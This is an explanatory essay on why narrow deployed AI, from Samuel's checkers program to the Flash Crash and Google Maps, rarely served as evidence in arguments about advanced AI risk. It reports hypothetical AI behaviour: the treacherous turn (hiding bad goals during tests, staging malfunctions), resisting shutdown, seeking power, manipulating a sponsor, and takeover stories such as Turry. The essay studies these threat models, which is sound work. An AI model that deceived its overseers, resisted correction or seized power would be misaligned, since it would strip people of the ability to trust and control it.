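# Why narrow deployed AI rarely figured in arguments about advanced AI risk

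## Narrow systems and the ways they can serve as evidence

Narrow AI is software built for one task or domain, such as planning a driving route, ranking posts in a feed or playing checkers. Millions of people were using such systems while philosophers and computer scientists developed the main arguments that far more capable AI could end in catastrophe, but those arguments seldom rely on evidence from them. Whether that was an oversight or sound judgement depends on what a narrow system can show about a much more general one. People were already disagreeing about this in 1960, over a program that played checkers.

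### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In May 1960, the journal *Science* published a lecture by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the comfortable belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was programs that learn to play games. The most successful was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel at IBM, and Samuel published a refutation of Wiener's lecture in *Science* that September.

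The program held a model of the board and looked some moves ahead. It could not look all the way to the end, since a full search would have meant about 10^40 choices, as Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told readers of *Fortune*. So it had to judge unfinished positions, which it did with a weighted sum:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as the balance of pieces or their mobility, and each w is that feature's weight. The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts the number of measures at over thirty. Samuel chose them, but the program adjusted the weights with experience. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described the correct weights, and even their signs, as "unknown and unspecified". A second routine stored past positions and their outcomes.

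Wiener was struck that after 10 to 20 hours of this the program could beat the man who wrote it. He concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He did not think the program was cleverer than people in general, because it was clumsy in the endgame and the chess programs of the day played like fair amateurs. He worried that a machine may finish its task before anyone has worked out how it is doing it, so that criticism comes too late to be useful.

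He then turned to machines that did not yet exist. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before the owner learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because real nuclear wars would kill everyone before they supplied enough experience. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

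Samuel's checkers program is good evidence for Wiener's claim that a designer can fail to foresee what his program will do. It provides no evidence about the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose, because the rules of checkers define winning completely and winning was what Samuel wanted. To illustrate that danger, Wiener had to rely on the factory, the war game and old stories about wishes, including the sorcerer's apprentice.

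Samuel saw nothing to fear in the same program. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his answer that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". He added, as quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, that "Wiener to the contrary", nothing comes out which has not been put in. He later told Burck that losing to his own program did not trouble him because it used no technique unknown to people. It won through memory, accuracy and speed, with "detailed but unimaginative" analysis, and he expected the same of any future machine chess champion. He thought machines would in time modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, and that learning how to show them would give people the understanding to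 keep control.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about what it means to put something into a machine, but hardly at all about the facts. Samuel had supplied the measures, the rule for adjusting the weights and the aim of winning, but not the weights themselves, and he could not have predicted the play. He therefore had control in the sense that the aims came from a person, but not in the sense of foresight. His reply also doesn't answer the bottle factory example, since a machine with no will of its own can ruin its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. It is a stronger answer to another passage, in which Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up ruling their masters.

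Samuel, too, extrapolated from his program, beyond checkers. He wrote in the abstract of his 1959 paper that its principles of learning apply to "many other situations", and Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the whole field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". His reassurance rested on the idea that nobody can make a machine intelligent without first understanding intelligence, which has not held up well. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on catastrophic risk from AI, write that developers still do not know what the systems they train are "really doing under the hood".

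### Terms, and why working AI drops out of view

Unlike narrow AI, a general model can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Large language models are the main example. Burden et al. describe how GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could add numbers, summarize text, answer questions and write poems, given only a different written instruction each time. Earlier language models did one job, such as translation, and did others badly. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because developers can train a general model further until it is useful for a single task. Whether a system is narrow therefore depends on the finished system, whatever technique it uses.

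Among narrow systems, recommenders and voice assistants matter especially because so many people use them. A recommender chooses and ranks items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. A voice assistant answers spoken questions and carries out simple commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. The assistants that became common in the 2010s could do only a limited set of things.

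Advanced AI risk is the risk of catastrophe from AI systems at least as capable as people across most domains. AI safety is the research community that formed around preventing accidents and loss of control, especially in advanced systems. AI ethics is the community that formed around bias, accountability and harm from systems already in use. The names are a little misleading, since both communities care about safety and make ethical claims. They have quarrelled over whose problems deserve attention.

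The word "AI" causes more trouble than any of these. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, is supposed to have complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The attribution is shaky, because the earliest known source, according to *Quote*, a post to the Ads-l mailing list, is Bertrand Meyer, who credited McCarthy with the remark in October 2011, after McCarthy's death. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and later books by Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all cite a 2012 article by Moshe Vardi for it. But other people in the field noticed the same thing. An essay in *The American Scholar* quotes a researcher, Pollack, who told *Wired* that once a problem is solved "we come to view it as just another computer system". The essayist replied that any sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology. On that view, people are right to stop calling the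 program AI, because the explanation reveals that it was never thinking.

The renaming distorts the record whoever is right about thinking. If "AI" means whatever computers cannot do yet, a route planner stops being AI about when it starts to work, and someone who asks how AI has behaved so far finds few cases besides laboratory projects and imagined machines. This removes harmless successes as well as failures, so it is hard to say in advance whether it makes AI look safer or more dangerous than it has been. Not everyone fell into the habit. Bostrom, for example, cites the remark in a chapter that also lists many systems in everyday use.

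### The argument for advanced AI risk

Suppose people build a system that plans and acts better than they do across most domains, and give it a goal. Goals are hard to state, so this one will probably differ from what they want, as the bottle factory's did. Whatever the goal, the system can usually achieve more of it with more resources, and will usually achieve less if somebody switches it off or changes its goal. A capable enough system therefore has reason to gain resources and avoid correction, even though nobody asked it to. If it is also capable enough to succeed, people may permanently lose control.

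The third step, called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Burden et al. trace the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who called these intermediate goals "drives", and to Bostrom. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions fits these goals rather well, because they derive from what the programmer specified even though the programmer may never have thought of them.

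Narrow systems provide better evidence about some steps of this argument than others. Almost any system that optimizes something can have a wrong goal, so deployed systems could in principle show how often designers get goals wrong and how fast they notice. But a checkers program has no representation of its operator or its off switch, so its lack of resistance to correction is no more informative than a calculator's.

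One objection to the argument, which Burden et al. attribute to Ben Garfinkel, makes the record of systems in use matter more. Most conceivable aeroplane designs leave some windows open, but this is a bad reason to expect open windows, because engineers select against them. Similarly, most conceivable goals might give a system reason to resist correction, while the systems people actually build have no such reason. Whether designers will avoid building systems that resist correction depends partly on whether moderately capable systems visibly misbehave early enough for designers to correct later ones. Burden et al. think gradual progress would help, but they warn that a system's ability to deceive could improve suddenly even if everything else improved slowly. In that case, a clean record in weaker systems would offer little reassurance about stronger ones.

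### Four uses of a case

A narrow system can enter this argument in at least four roles, and each asks something different of the facts.

- As an illustration of a mechanism: a factory that maximizes output fills its yard with bottles nobody will buy.
- As a precedent: in the 1960s people credited ELIZA, a simple conversation program, with understanding them, so people may trust later machines too readily.
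- As a contrast: a checkers program can only move pieces, whereas an advanced system could acquire money or copy itself.
- As a member of the reference class, the set of past cases from which one predicts a new one: computers have mostly done good so far, so the next ones probably will too.

An illustration can be hypothetical. Wiener needed only a plausible mechanism, so showing that no bottle factory ever went bankrupt in this way does not refute him. For the same reason, the example gives no idea of how likely the outcome is. Burck made roughly this complaint about two other critics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned that a computer might plot a new highway from physical factors alone and overlook the ugliness it would cause. He wrote that such warnings came "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", though he granted that they made a valid point.

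An event cited as a precedent must actually have happened, and its details matter. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, explains that ELIZA followed a script. It answered a word like "mother" with a request to hear more about the family, and when nothing in the script matched, it returned to an earlier topic that the user had introduced with "my". Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when people took this for thought and when some proposed such programs for cheap psychotherapy. The case is strong evidence about users but almost none about machines. Even basic facts can be hard to establish, including how well Samuel's checkers program played. Brooks reports that it had beaten the Connecticut state champion by 1961. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* recounts that when Chinook, a far stronger checkers program, analyzed the program's game against a player named Nealey in the 1990s,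 it found serious blunders on both sides. One was a move by Samuel's program that should have let Nealey escape with a draw, which nobody had pointed out in print before.

A contrast between narrow and advanced AI works only as long as the difference is real and bears on the danger. It can also support opposite conclusions. One writer may say that a checkers program is harmless because it is confined to a board, so its harmlessness proves nothing about systems without such limits. Another may take the same fact as a reason to keep future systems confined. The contrast weakens if deployed systems start to act more widely, as when a program that used to recommend purchases begins to make them.

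Reference classes cause the most trouble because someone has to decide which cases are alike. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, looked back over two decades and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had contributed so much to human progress. But he also noted that computers had mainly been used to store and process information. Twenty years of that is a weak test of a warning about machines that learn and act faster than people can follow. Wiener had already rejected this kind of inference. He wrote that nineteenth-century machines "involved only power" and that assumptions about them do not carry over to machines that communicate and, to a degree, think. Pessimists Archive uses past warnings as its reference class instead of past machines, and places Wiener among prophets whose predictions failed.

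Early AI researchers made a similar leap about capability. Grabiner describes how some of them wrote a chess program or a puzzle solver and then announced that they were on the way to simulating thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared this to trying to reach the moon by climbing trees. Reference classes can still provide legitimate evidence, though. Burden et al. cite an investigation by AI Impacts, a research group, which found that sudden jumps have been rare in the history of technology. That does not rule out a sudden jump in AI, but anyone who expects one needs specific reasons why AI should be different.

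## The argument that narrow systems reveal little about the danger

One reason to expect advanced AI to be different is that it would have to act in situations nobody had planned for. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that keeping such a system safe is a different kind of problem from keeping a bank's software safe. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and much of the argument for advanced AI risk comes from them. They started their argument in the paper with a narrow system.

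### The mortgage algorithm, the toaster and Deep Blue

In their example, a bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging that the algorithm discriminates by race. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. Yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been dropping, and when somebody submits ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. The algorithm might be using applicants' addresses, which show who was born in or used to live in poor areas. An auditor could discover this if the algorithm were a decision tree, which is a readable series of questions about each applicant, but perhaps not if it were a complicated neural network.

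Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that something like this might already be happening. They wanted algorithms that take over social functions to be open to inspection, predictable to the people they govern and hard to manipulate, with someone responsible for their failures. But they then moved from the bank example to general AI. They wrote that safety problems within one domain are relatively easy to envisage, whereas a general system working across many unpredictable contexts poses "a qualitatively different class of problem".

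They explained the difference with a toaster and a chess program. The designer of a toaster thinks about bread and what the heating element will do to it. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's head, so cloth put in the toaster may catch fire. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, already breaks this pattern. Its programmers could not list a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions and following such a list would have produced chess no better than their own. They gave up predicting its moves, but they had good reason to be confident that those moves would tend to lead to winning positions.

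A general system would need a guarantee of that second kind, but nobody has defined "not harmful to humans" the way the rules of chess define winning. The system would also have to work out the distant consequences of its own actions in situations its designers never considered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared its designer to an engineer who promises that his airplane is very safe but has no idea how it will fly, or whether it will flap its wings. They concluded that people would have to verify what the system is trying to do, since they could not check its behavior in every context.

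Bostrom and Yudkowsky relied on Deep Blue as Wiener had relied on Samuel's checkers program, but they set aside the evidence about harm.

Their reason for doing so is weaker than it looks, because the bank in their own example did not find the problem easy to foresee. It had blinded the algorithm to race and believed discrimination was impossible. The auditor who discovers the role of addresses also does, on a small scale, what they say general AI will require, which is to look inside the system and see what it selects for. But the mortgage algorithm can only approve or reject, so any fault must show up as wrong approvals or wrong rejections, which people can count. Nobody could list all the ways a fault might show up in a system that can do almost anything. The record of narrow systems may therefore understate how hard the general problem is, which is a reason to read it with care but not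 much of a reason to leave it out.

### The Flash Crash

Bostrom discusses deployed systems at greater length in *Superintelligence* (2014). His first chapter covers hearing aids that filter out noise, route-finders that advise drivers, recommenders that suggest books and albums, spam filters, programs that help doctors diagnose breast cancer, and Apple's voice assistant Siri. He calls Google's search engine arguably the greatest AI system yet built. He classes essentially everything in use as narrow, but adds that many of these systems contain parts, such as planners and classifiers, that might one day be used in a general system.

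In this chapter, Bostrom surveys what AI could do and hardly discusses safety. The only accident he describes comes from finance. His main lesson from game-playing programs is also about ability. A special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough to play chess at grandmaster level, which people once supposed would take a good deal of general intelligence. Success at a hard task was therefore poor evidence of general ability.

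By the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices had fallen 4% on worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell a large number of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, which it used as a measure of how easily the market could absorb sales. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and, following their own rules, quickly resold them. Few ordinary investors were buying, so these programs mostly sold the same contracts back and forth to one another. This raised trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

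A simplified model shows how a rule that normally works can do this. Suppose the program sells a fraction k of the previous minute's volume, that other people's trading comes to V contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times. Its sales S then follow

S(next minute) = k × (V + m × S(this minute))

While km is below 1, sales settle at a steady level. Once contracts circulate fast enough for km to reach 1, sales grow every minute, however few real buyers there are.

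High-frequency traders eventually began to withdraw, leaving even fewer buyers, and prices kept falling. At 2:45 p.m. the exchange's automatic stop halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon recovered most of the loss. At the lowest point the market had lost a trillion dollars, and some shares had traded at one cent or at $100,000. The exchanges and regulators cancelled every trade priced 60% or more above or below the pre-crash level.

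Bostrom calls his own account of this a "digression", because the programs were not very intelligent and the threat was fundamentally different from the one his book is about. He draws three lessons from it anyway:

- Simple components can interact in complicated ways, so that risk builds up and nobody notices until something goes wrong.
- Competent professionals can give a program an instruction that rests on a normally sound assumption, here that volume measures liquidity, and the program will keep following it after the assumption has failed.
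- When events move too fast for people to react, safety depends on automatic measures that somebody installed beforehand.

He adds that the last two lessons anticipate themes of the rest of the book, so "digression" seems too modest a word. The lesson about the failed assumption is close to that of Wiener's bottle factory, but this failure actually happened. A proxy objective, meaning a measurable quantity that a program optimizes or follows in place of what people want, stopped serving its purpose within minutes and at enormous scale. This is stronger evidence that goals are hard to specify than anything Wiener had.

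The lesson about automatic safety measures applies less well to advanced AI. The exchange's stop worked against programs that had no plan for getting around it, which is weak evidence that a similar stop would work against a system that foresees it and prepares for it.

People also disagree about what caused the crash. Fortune (2017) blames the fund, which had removed the price and time safeguards from its selling program. In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the philosopher of science James Owen Weatherall rejects the search for a culprit. He thinks the crash was not a fluke, because markets behave like slopes before an avalanche, where a small disturbance can have an extreme effect. Later events fit Weatherall's view a bit better, since Fortune itself lists smaller flash crashes in Treasury bonds in 2014, in the dollar and in shares in 2015, and in silver in 2017. But one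 would also expect smaller crashes if some of the fixes had worked. The dispute matters because a better selling program would solve the problem if Fortune is right, but might only postpone it if Weatherall is.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom makes his main argument against relying on the record of deployed systems later in the book, through a story. He imagines years in which AI operates more and more trains, cars and military drones. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's errors of judgment, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. They have statistics to support this, while the pessimists have only armchair philosophy and a history of false alarms. Then a research group builds a general system, tests it in a sealed environment, finds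 it cooperative, and lets it out, with disastrous results.

He calls this the treacherous turn: an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops doing so once it is strong enough to win. As a prediction it is hard to assess, but as an argument about evidence it is fairly precise. A clean record supports the belief that a system is safe only to the extent that an unsafe system would have produced a worse one. In terms of odds,

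odds of safe after testing = odds of safe before × P(clean record if safe) / P(clean record if unsafe)

Suppose, for illustration, that a driverless car with poor judgment would get through a long road test without an accident one time in a hundred, and that a good car would nearly always do so. A clean test then multiplies the odds that the car is good by about a hundred. But a system that has bad goals, and understands that its makers will shut it down if it shows them, would pass a test nearly as often as a good system, so a clean test would leave the odds roughly unchanged.

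The statistics in Bostrom's story are accurate, and for cars the conclusion is correct. But the statistics measure mistakes, which become rarer as systems become more capable. A system could also do harm because it is capable and pursues a goal nobody wanted it to have. Such harm cannot appear in data from systems too weak to do it, so even a long trend in harm from mistakes is no guide to it.

The system need not deceive anyone for this to happen. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do that is the intended one, being useful and pleasant, so the AI behaves that way. When it becomes capable enough, it finds that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. This version seems to merit more attention than it usually gets, because it requires much less of the system than a long-term plot does.

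An argument this strong makes it hard to say what could count against it. Good behavior can't, because it may be a pretense. Bostrom also describes an AI that malfunctions on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way. The engineers who investigate believe they have learned something, so they put more trust in their next system, which has a similar goal and gets the chance to pursue it. If failures may also be staged, nothing a sufficiently capable system does can show that it is safe.

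But that conclusion applies only to systems capable of the pretense. To fake a malfunction, a system needs some model of the engineers, their postmortem and what they will build next. A program that sells futures in proportion to volume has no such model, so its failure is real. The possibility of a treacherous turn therefore means that narrow systems' good records don't show that much more capable systems are safe. It is no reason to ignore narrow systems' failures, and Bostrom had in effect conceded this when he drew lessons from the Flash Crash.

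Some evidence could also count against the treacherous turn itself, although a route planner cannot provide evidence either way. One source would be a reliable way of inspecting a system's goals, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought might be possible. Another would be systems of middling ability. An AI that can just about conceive of deceiving its makers will probably be bad at it, so gradual progress should produce clumsy attempts that people catch. If many such systems had good opportunities and never tried, the argument would look weaker, although evidence that general models notice tests makes such a result harder to trust. If people did catch clumsy attempts, that would support Bostrom's mechanism but cast doubt on his claim that the turn comes without warning.

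### From an argument to a definition

Bostrom argued that there is a gap between narrow and advanced systems. Later writers tended to build that gap into their terminology, where it is easier to miss. The clearest case is Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part essay on his blog Wait But Why. Urban divides AI into artificial narrow intelligence (ANI); artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people in every area; and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds them.

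Urban's examples of ANI include anti-lock brakes, map apps, Pandora's music recommendations, Siri, spam filters and Facebook's news feed. He writes that such systems "aren't especially scary". At worst, he thinks, one could cause an isolated catastrophe, such as a power cut, a nuclear plant malfunction or a financial crash, but it could not threaten humanity's existence. He considers narrow systems important because each new one adds "another brick" to the road toward AGI and ASI. He therefore treats a recommender as evidence of how fast AI is progressing, but hardly as evidence of how AI goes wrong.

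Urban covers the Flash Crash in one sentence, in which a single ANI reacts wrongly to an unexpected situation and the market briefly plummets. He leaves out Bostrom's first lesson, that simple programs caused the crash by interacting with one another. Without that lesson, the crash looks like an ordinary bug and is easier to classify as an isolated catastrophe.

In the second part, on Wait But Why, narrow systems appear again as illustrations and as a source of false comfort. Urban uses a GPS device, whose goal is to give efficient directions, to explain that AI systems have the goals their makers gave them. He also says that experience with the "relatively impotent" AI of the day makes it hard to believe in anything more dramatic. Then he tells a story about Turry, a machine that a small company builds to write marketing notes by hand. Turry improves herself, and the engineers connect her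 to the internet for an hour, reasoning that she is harmless because she is still far below human level. She later kills everyone and fills the Earth with stacks of notes. The story fits awkwardly with Urban's own categories, because Turry starts out as a narrow system and the engineers' fatal mistake is to assume that this makes her safe.

The scheme spread anyway. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has recorded Urban's essay for its audio series of course readings. TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022) complains that too many corporate and government presentations begin with the three categories, and argues that the categories impose a false continuum on the subject. Even LessWrong's *Narrow AI*, a reference page on a forum where much of this debate took place, acknowledges that generality comes in degrees and that large language models already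 have a fair amount of it.

A more careful version came from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoided the word "narrow" as far as he could, because he thought the usual contrast confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
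- Agentic planning: it has objectives, uses some picture of how the world works to decide how to reach them, and then acts on that decision.
- Strategic awareness: that picture is good enough to show, fairly accurately, what the system would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

Some systems in 2021 met some of these conditions but not others. A thermostat doesn't plan, but AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, does. Carlsmith thought that some self-driving cars do too, though he admitted that he had not investigated them. AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board. A car, as he understood it, combines route planning like that of Google Maps with short-term predictions about traffic. Neither could predict, for example, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

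Strategic awareness is the most important condition here, because a system without it has no reason to hide anything. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) pairs it with the related condition of situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Bostrom's plotting AI needs to know both of these things.

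Carlsmith concentrated on AI systems that seek power because, he argued, they would work against the people trying to stop them. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown, by contrast, is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Other AI systems might do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't fight to keep that power. Carlsmith therefore found it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct that harm before it became existential.

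This is a good argument about the size of the worst case, but its claim about noticing and correcting harm concerns narrow systems, so their record can test it. So far the evidence is mixed. The exchange halted the Flash Crash in minutes, but smaller crashes kept happening. In the hypothetical mortgage example, the bank denies the problem until somebody runs a test. A harm can persist without anything defending it if people do not see it or somebody makes money from it.

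Carlsmith also noted that the AI systems then in use lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and that this might be a clue about which kinds of system will be worth building. Many tasks may not need either property. He acknowledged that this counts against his premise that companies will have strong incentives to build the dangerous kind, which has both, but he gave reasons to expect those incentives anyway. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler went further and described advanced AI as a large collection of services, some narrow and some broad, in which agents are only one product among many. If he is right, today's narrow systems belong in the same reference class as advanced AI after all. Carlsmith was far from certain about any step in his own argument, and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he later raised to above 10%.

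Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more confident. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about AI that is, in the words of The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, "smarter than humans at everything". They want a worldwide halt to large-scale general AI development. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, they might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because these would not threaten humanity's existence. They also use the chess engine Stockfish, much as Yudkowsky once used Deep Blue, to illustrate that a person can be sure of losing without being able to predict the winning moves.

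By 2025 millions of people were also using general models, and Soares applied the old argument to those. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why the mostly helpful behavior of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope. Soares answered that an AI in training may mostly do what people want and still want something quite different if it became smarter. His answer is consistent with the treacherous turn, but it shows that narrowness was never the real reason for discounting the record. Soares discounts good behavior by any system that is not yet smart enough to be dangerous, and that will include every system people can safely observe.

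Critics of the book object to this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that they expected evidence but found theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. They point out that one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. They have a stake in the matter, since they were responding to claims that their own work will destroy the world, but their description is a fair challenge. Lawfare makes a narrower complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Any clumsy attempts at deception should appear during that period.

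### Davis's reply to Bostrom

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had attacked the argument on different grounds when *Superintelligence* came out. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), he called the book's first three chapters, including the survey of existing AI, the best account of the material he had seen, but he rejected most of the rest.

Davis thought Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit and reliably brings power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that made humans dominant. Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before it, with no such effect. A supercomputer might compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, or as an elephant does to a mouse. In the second case, the pivot in the treacherous turn may never arrive, because being cleverer than people would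 not be enough to beat them.

Davis also denied that it is especially hard to give a machine ethics. A master manipulator would need to understand what people consider moral, and he saw no technical difficulty in getting a system that understands morality to follow it. He suggested choosing a set of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences. Bostrom's sponsor example directly counters this argument, because the AI with the electrodes could know that its sponsor would object, but its goal does not depend on whether the sponsor objects. The central question is therefore whether developers can make a system act on what it understands, and a system that understands hardly anything about people, such as a spam filter, cannot help settle that.

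Davis did not appeal to the record of deployed systems. He could have cited the exchange's automatic stop when he argued that an off switch is easy to build, but he reasoned from first principles, as Bostrom mostly did. He came closest to using that record when he proposed that conventional programs "whose behavior is very well understood" should control power grids and nuclear weapons. The Flash Crash is an awkward case for that proposal. The fund's selling program followed a simple rule that anyone who read it could have understood, but nobody had foreseen how the program would behave in a market full of other programs.

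## Route planners and voice assistants as evidence that advanced AI could be safe

Two years before Davis wrote his review, Holden Karnofsky had made the argument from ordinary software that Davis left out. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called, in May 2012. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Few people in this debate have relied so heavily on programs the public already used.

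### Karnofsky's argument from Google Maps

Karnofsky observed that Google Maps was far better than he was at planning routes. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. If he disliked the route he could change the settings or ignore it, and there was no reason for the program to trick him. He thought nearly all software worked this way, including Google Search, Siri and the chess engine Rybka. IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

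He called this kind of system a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which carries out the action it selects.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action would make some quantity P largest, given the data D | Work out which action would make some quantity P largest, given the data D |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

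Step 1 is the hard part, and a programmer who has managed it can choose which step 2 to write. Nothing in the left-hand column instructs the program to make P large in the world, so Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that a tool wants anything. A tool might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". People could also use one to study how to make agents safe, which might make the institute's theoretical work unnecessary.

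He was particularly bothered that the institute seemed to have assumed its answer. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which people had often recommended to him, defined an artificial intelligence as a system that tries to accomplish goals by acting in the world. A tool doesn't meet that definition, so the paper could offer no evidence on whether advanced AI might be a tool.

Karnofsky had discussed much of this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited record of their call and the emails that followed. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call and suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might within a few years have insights that changed everyone's opinion of what intelligent systems are like. Tallinn doubted it, except possibly in Google's case, and said he would look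 to neuroscientists and to startups working on general AI. If people expected so little from the companies with the most AI in use, it isn't surprising that they seldom studied those companies' products for clues about risk.

In the emails, Karnofsky wrote out a "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, goes through every possible action, predicts each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn worried about the prediction step, because a program that could predict the results of any action would be powerful enough that a trivial "master" program could turn it into an agent, by repeatedly querying it for the next action and then taking that action. He imagined a master program that kept querying it for which data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere.

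He then argued that Karnofsky's system either was a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level in some crucial respect, or only seemed safe because they were imagining it working on narrow problems.

Karnofsky denied that his system had to be narrow. He agreed it would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, including control of the world. He was less worried about people connecting such systems to machinery. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but companies now run driverless taxis.

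### Why a route planner does not manipulate its user

To judge Tallinn's dilemma, it helps to know how a route planner works. The program treats the map as a graph, in which junctions are points and roads are links between them, each with a travel time. One standard way to search a graph is called A* (pronounced "A star"). For each junction n that the search has reached, the program computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

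where g(n) is the number of minutes from the start to n, and h(n) is an optimistic estimate of the minutes remaining, such as the straight-line distance divided by the highest speed limit. The program always extends the route with the lowest f. Suppose junction A is 10 minutes from the start and at least 20 from the destination, while junction B is 5 minutes from the start and at least 32 from the destination. A scores 30 and B scores 37, so the program explores beyond A first. If it finds a complete route through A that takes 35 minutes, it can ignore everything beyond B, because no route through B can take less than 37.

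The search compares roads by travel time and doesn't model the driver. Its options don't include telling the driver that a bridge has closed, however useful that might be. This is a strong reason to trust a route planner, but it puts Google Maps on the first horn of Tallinn's dilemma. A system that plans a company merger or a course of medical treatment has to predict how people will respond. Once it models people's beliefs, its search can include actions that change them.

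### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) accused Karnofsky of describing a program in English and assuming he had designed it. Yudkowsky thought "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" was easy to say but hard to turn into mathematics.

He began with the loop through every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. If A* were too slow, a programmer might multiply the heuristic h by a number above 1, which speeds up the search but no longer guarantees the best route. With a multiplier of 1.5, a trip that could take 40 minutes might take up to 60. A system planning across all domains would be far from able to find the best answer, so its plans would depend partly on what the user asked for and partly on which plans its search happened to find easily.

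Yudkowsky said Karnofsky had yet to explain how four components would work: one that works out what the user wants, one that predicts the consequences of actions, one that plans without trying everything, and one that explains the plan. Karnofsky had thought only prediction needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Yudkowsky thought explaining the plan, which Karnofsky had written as a single line of code, was also a serious problem.

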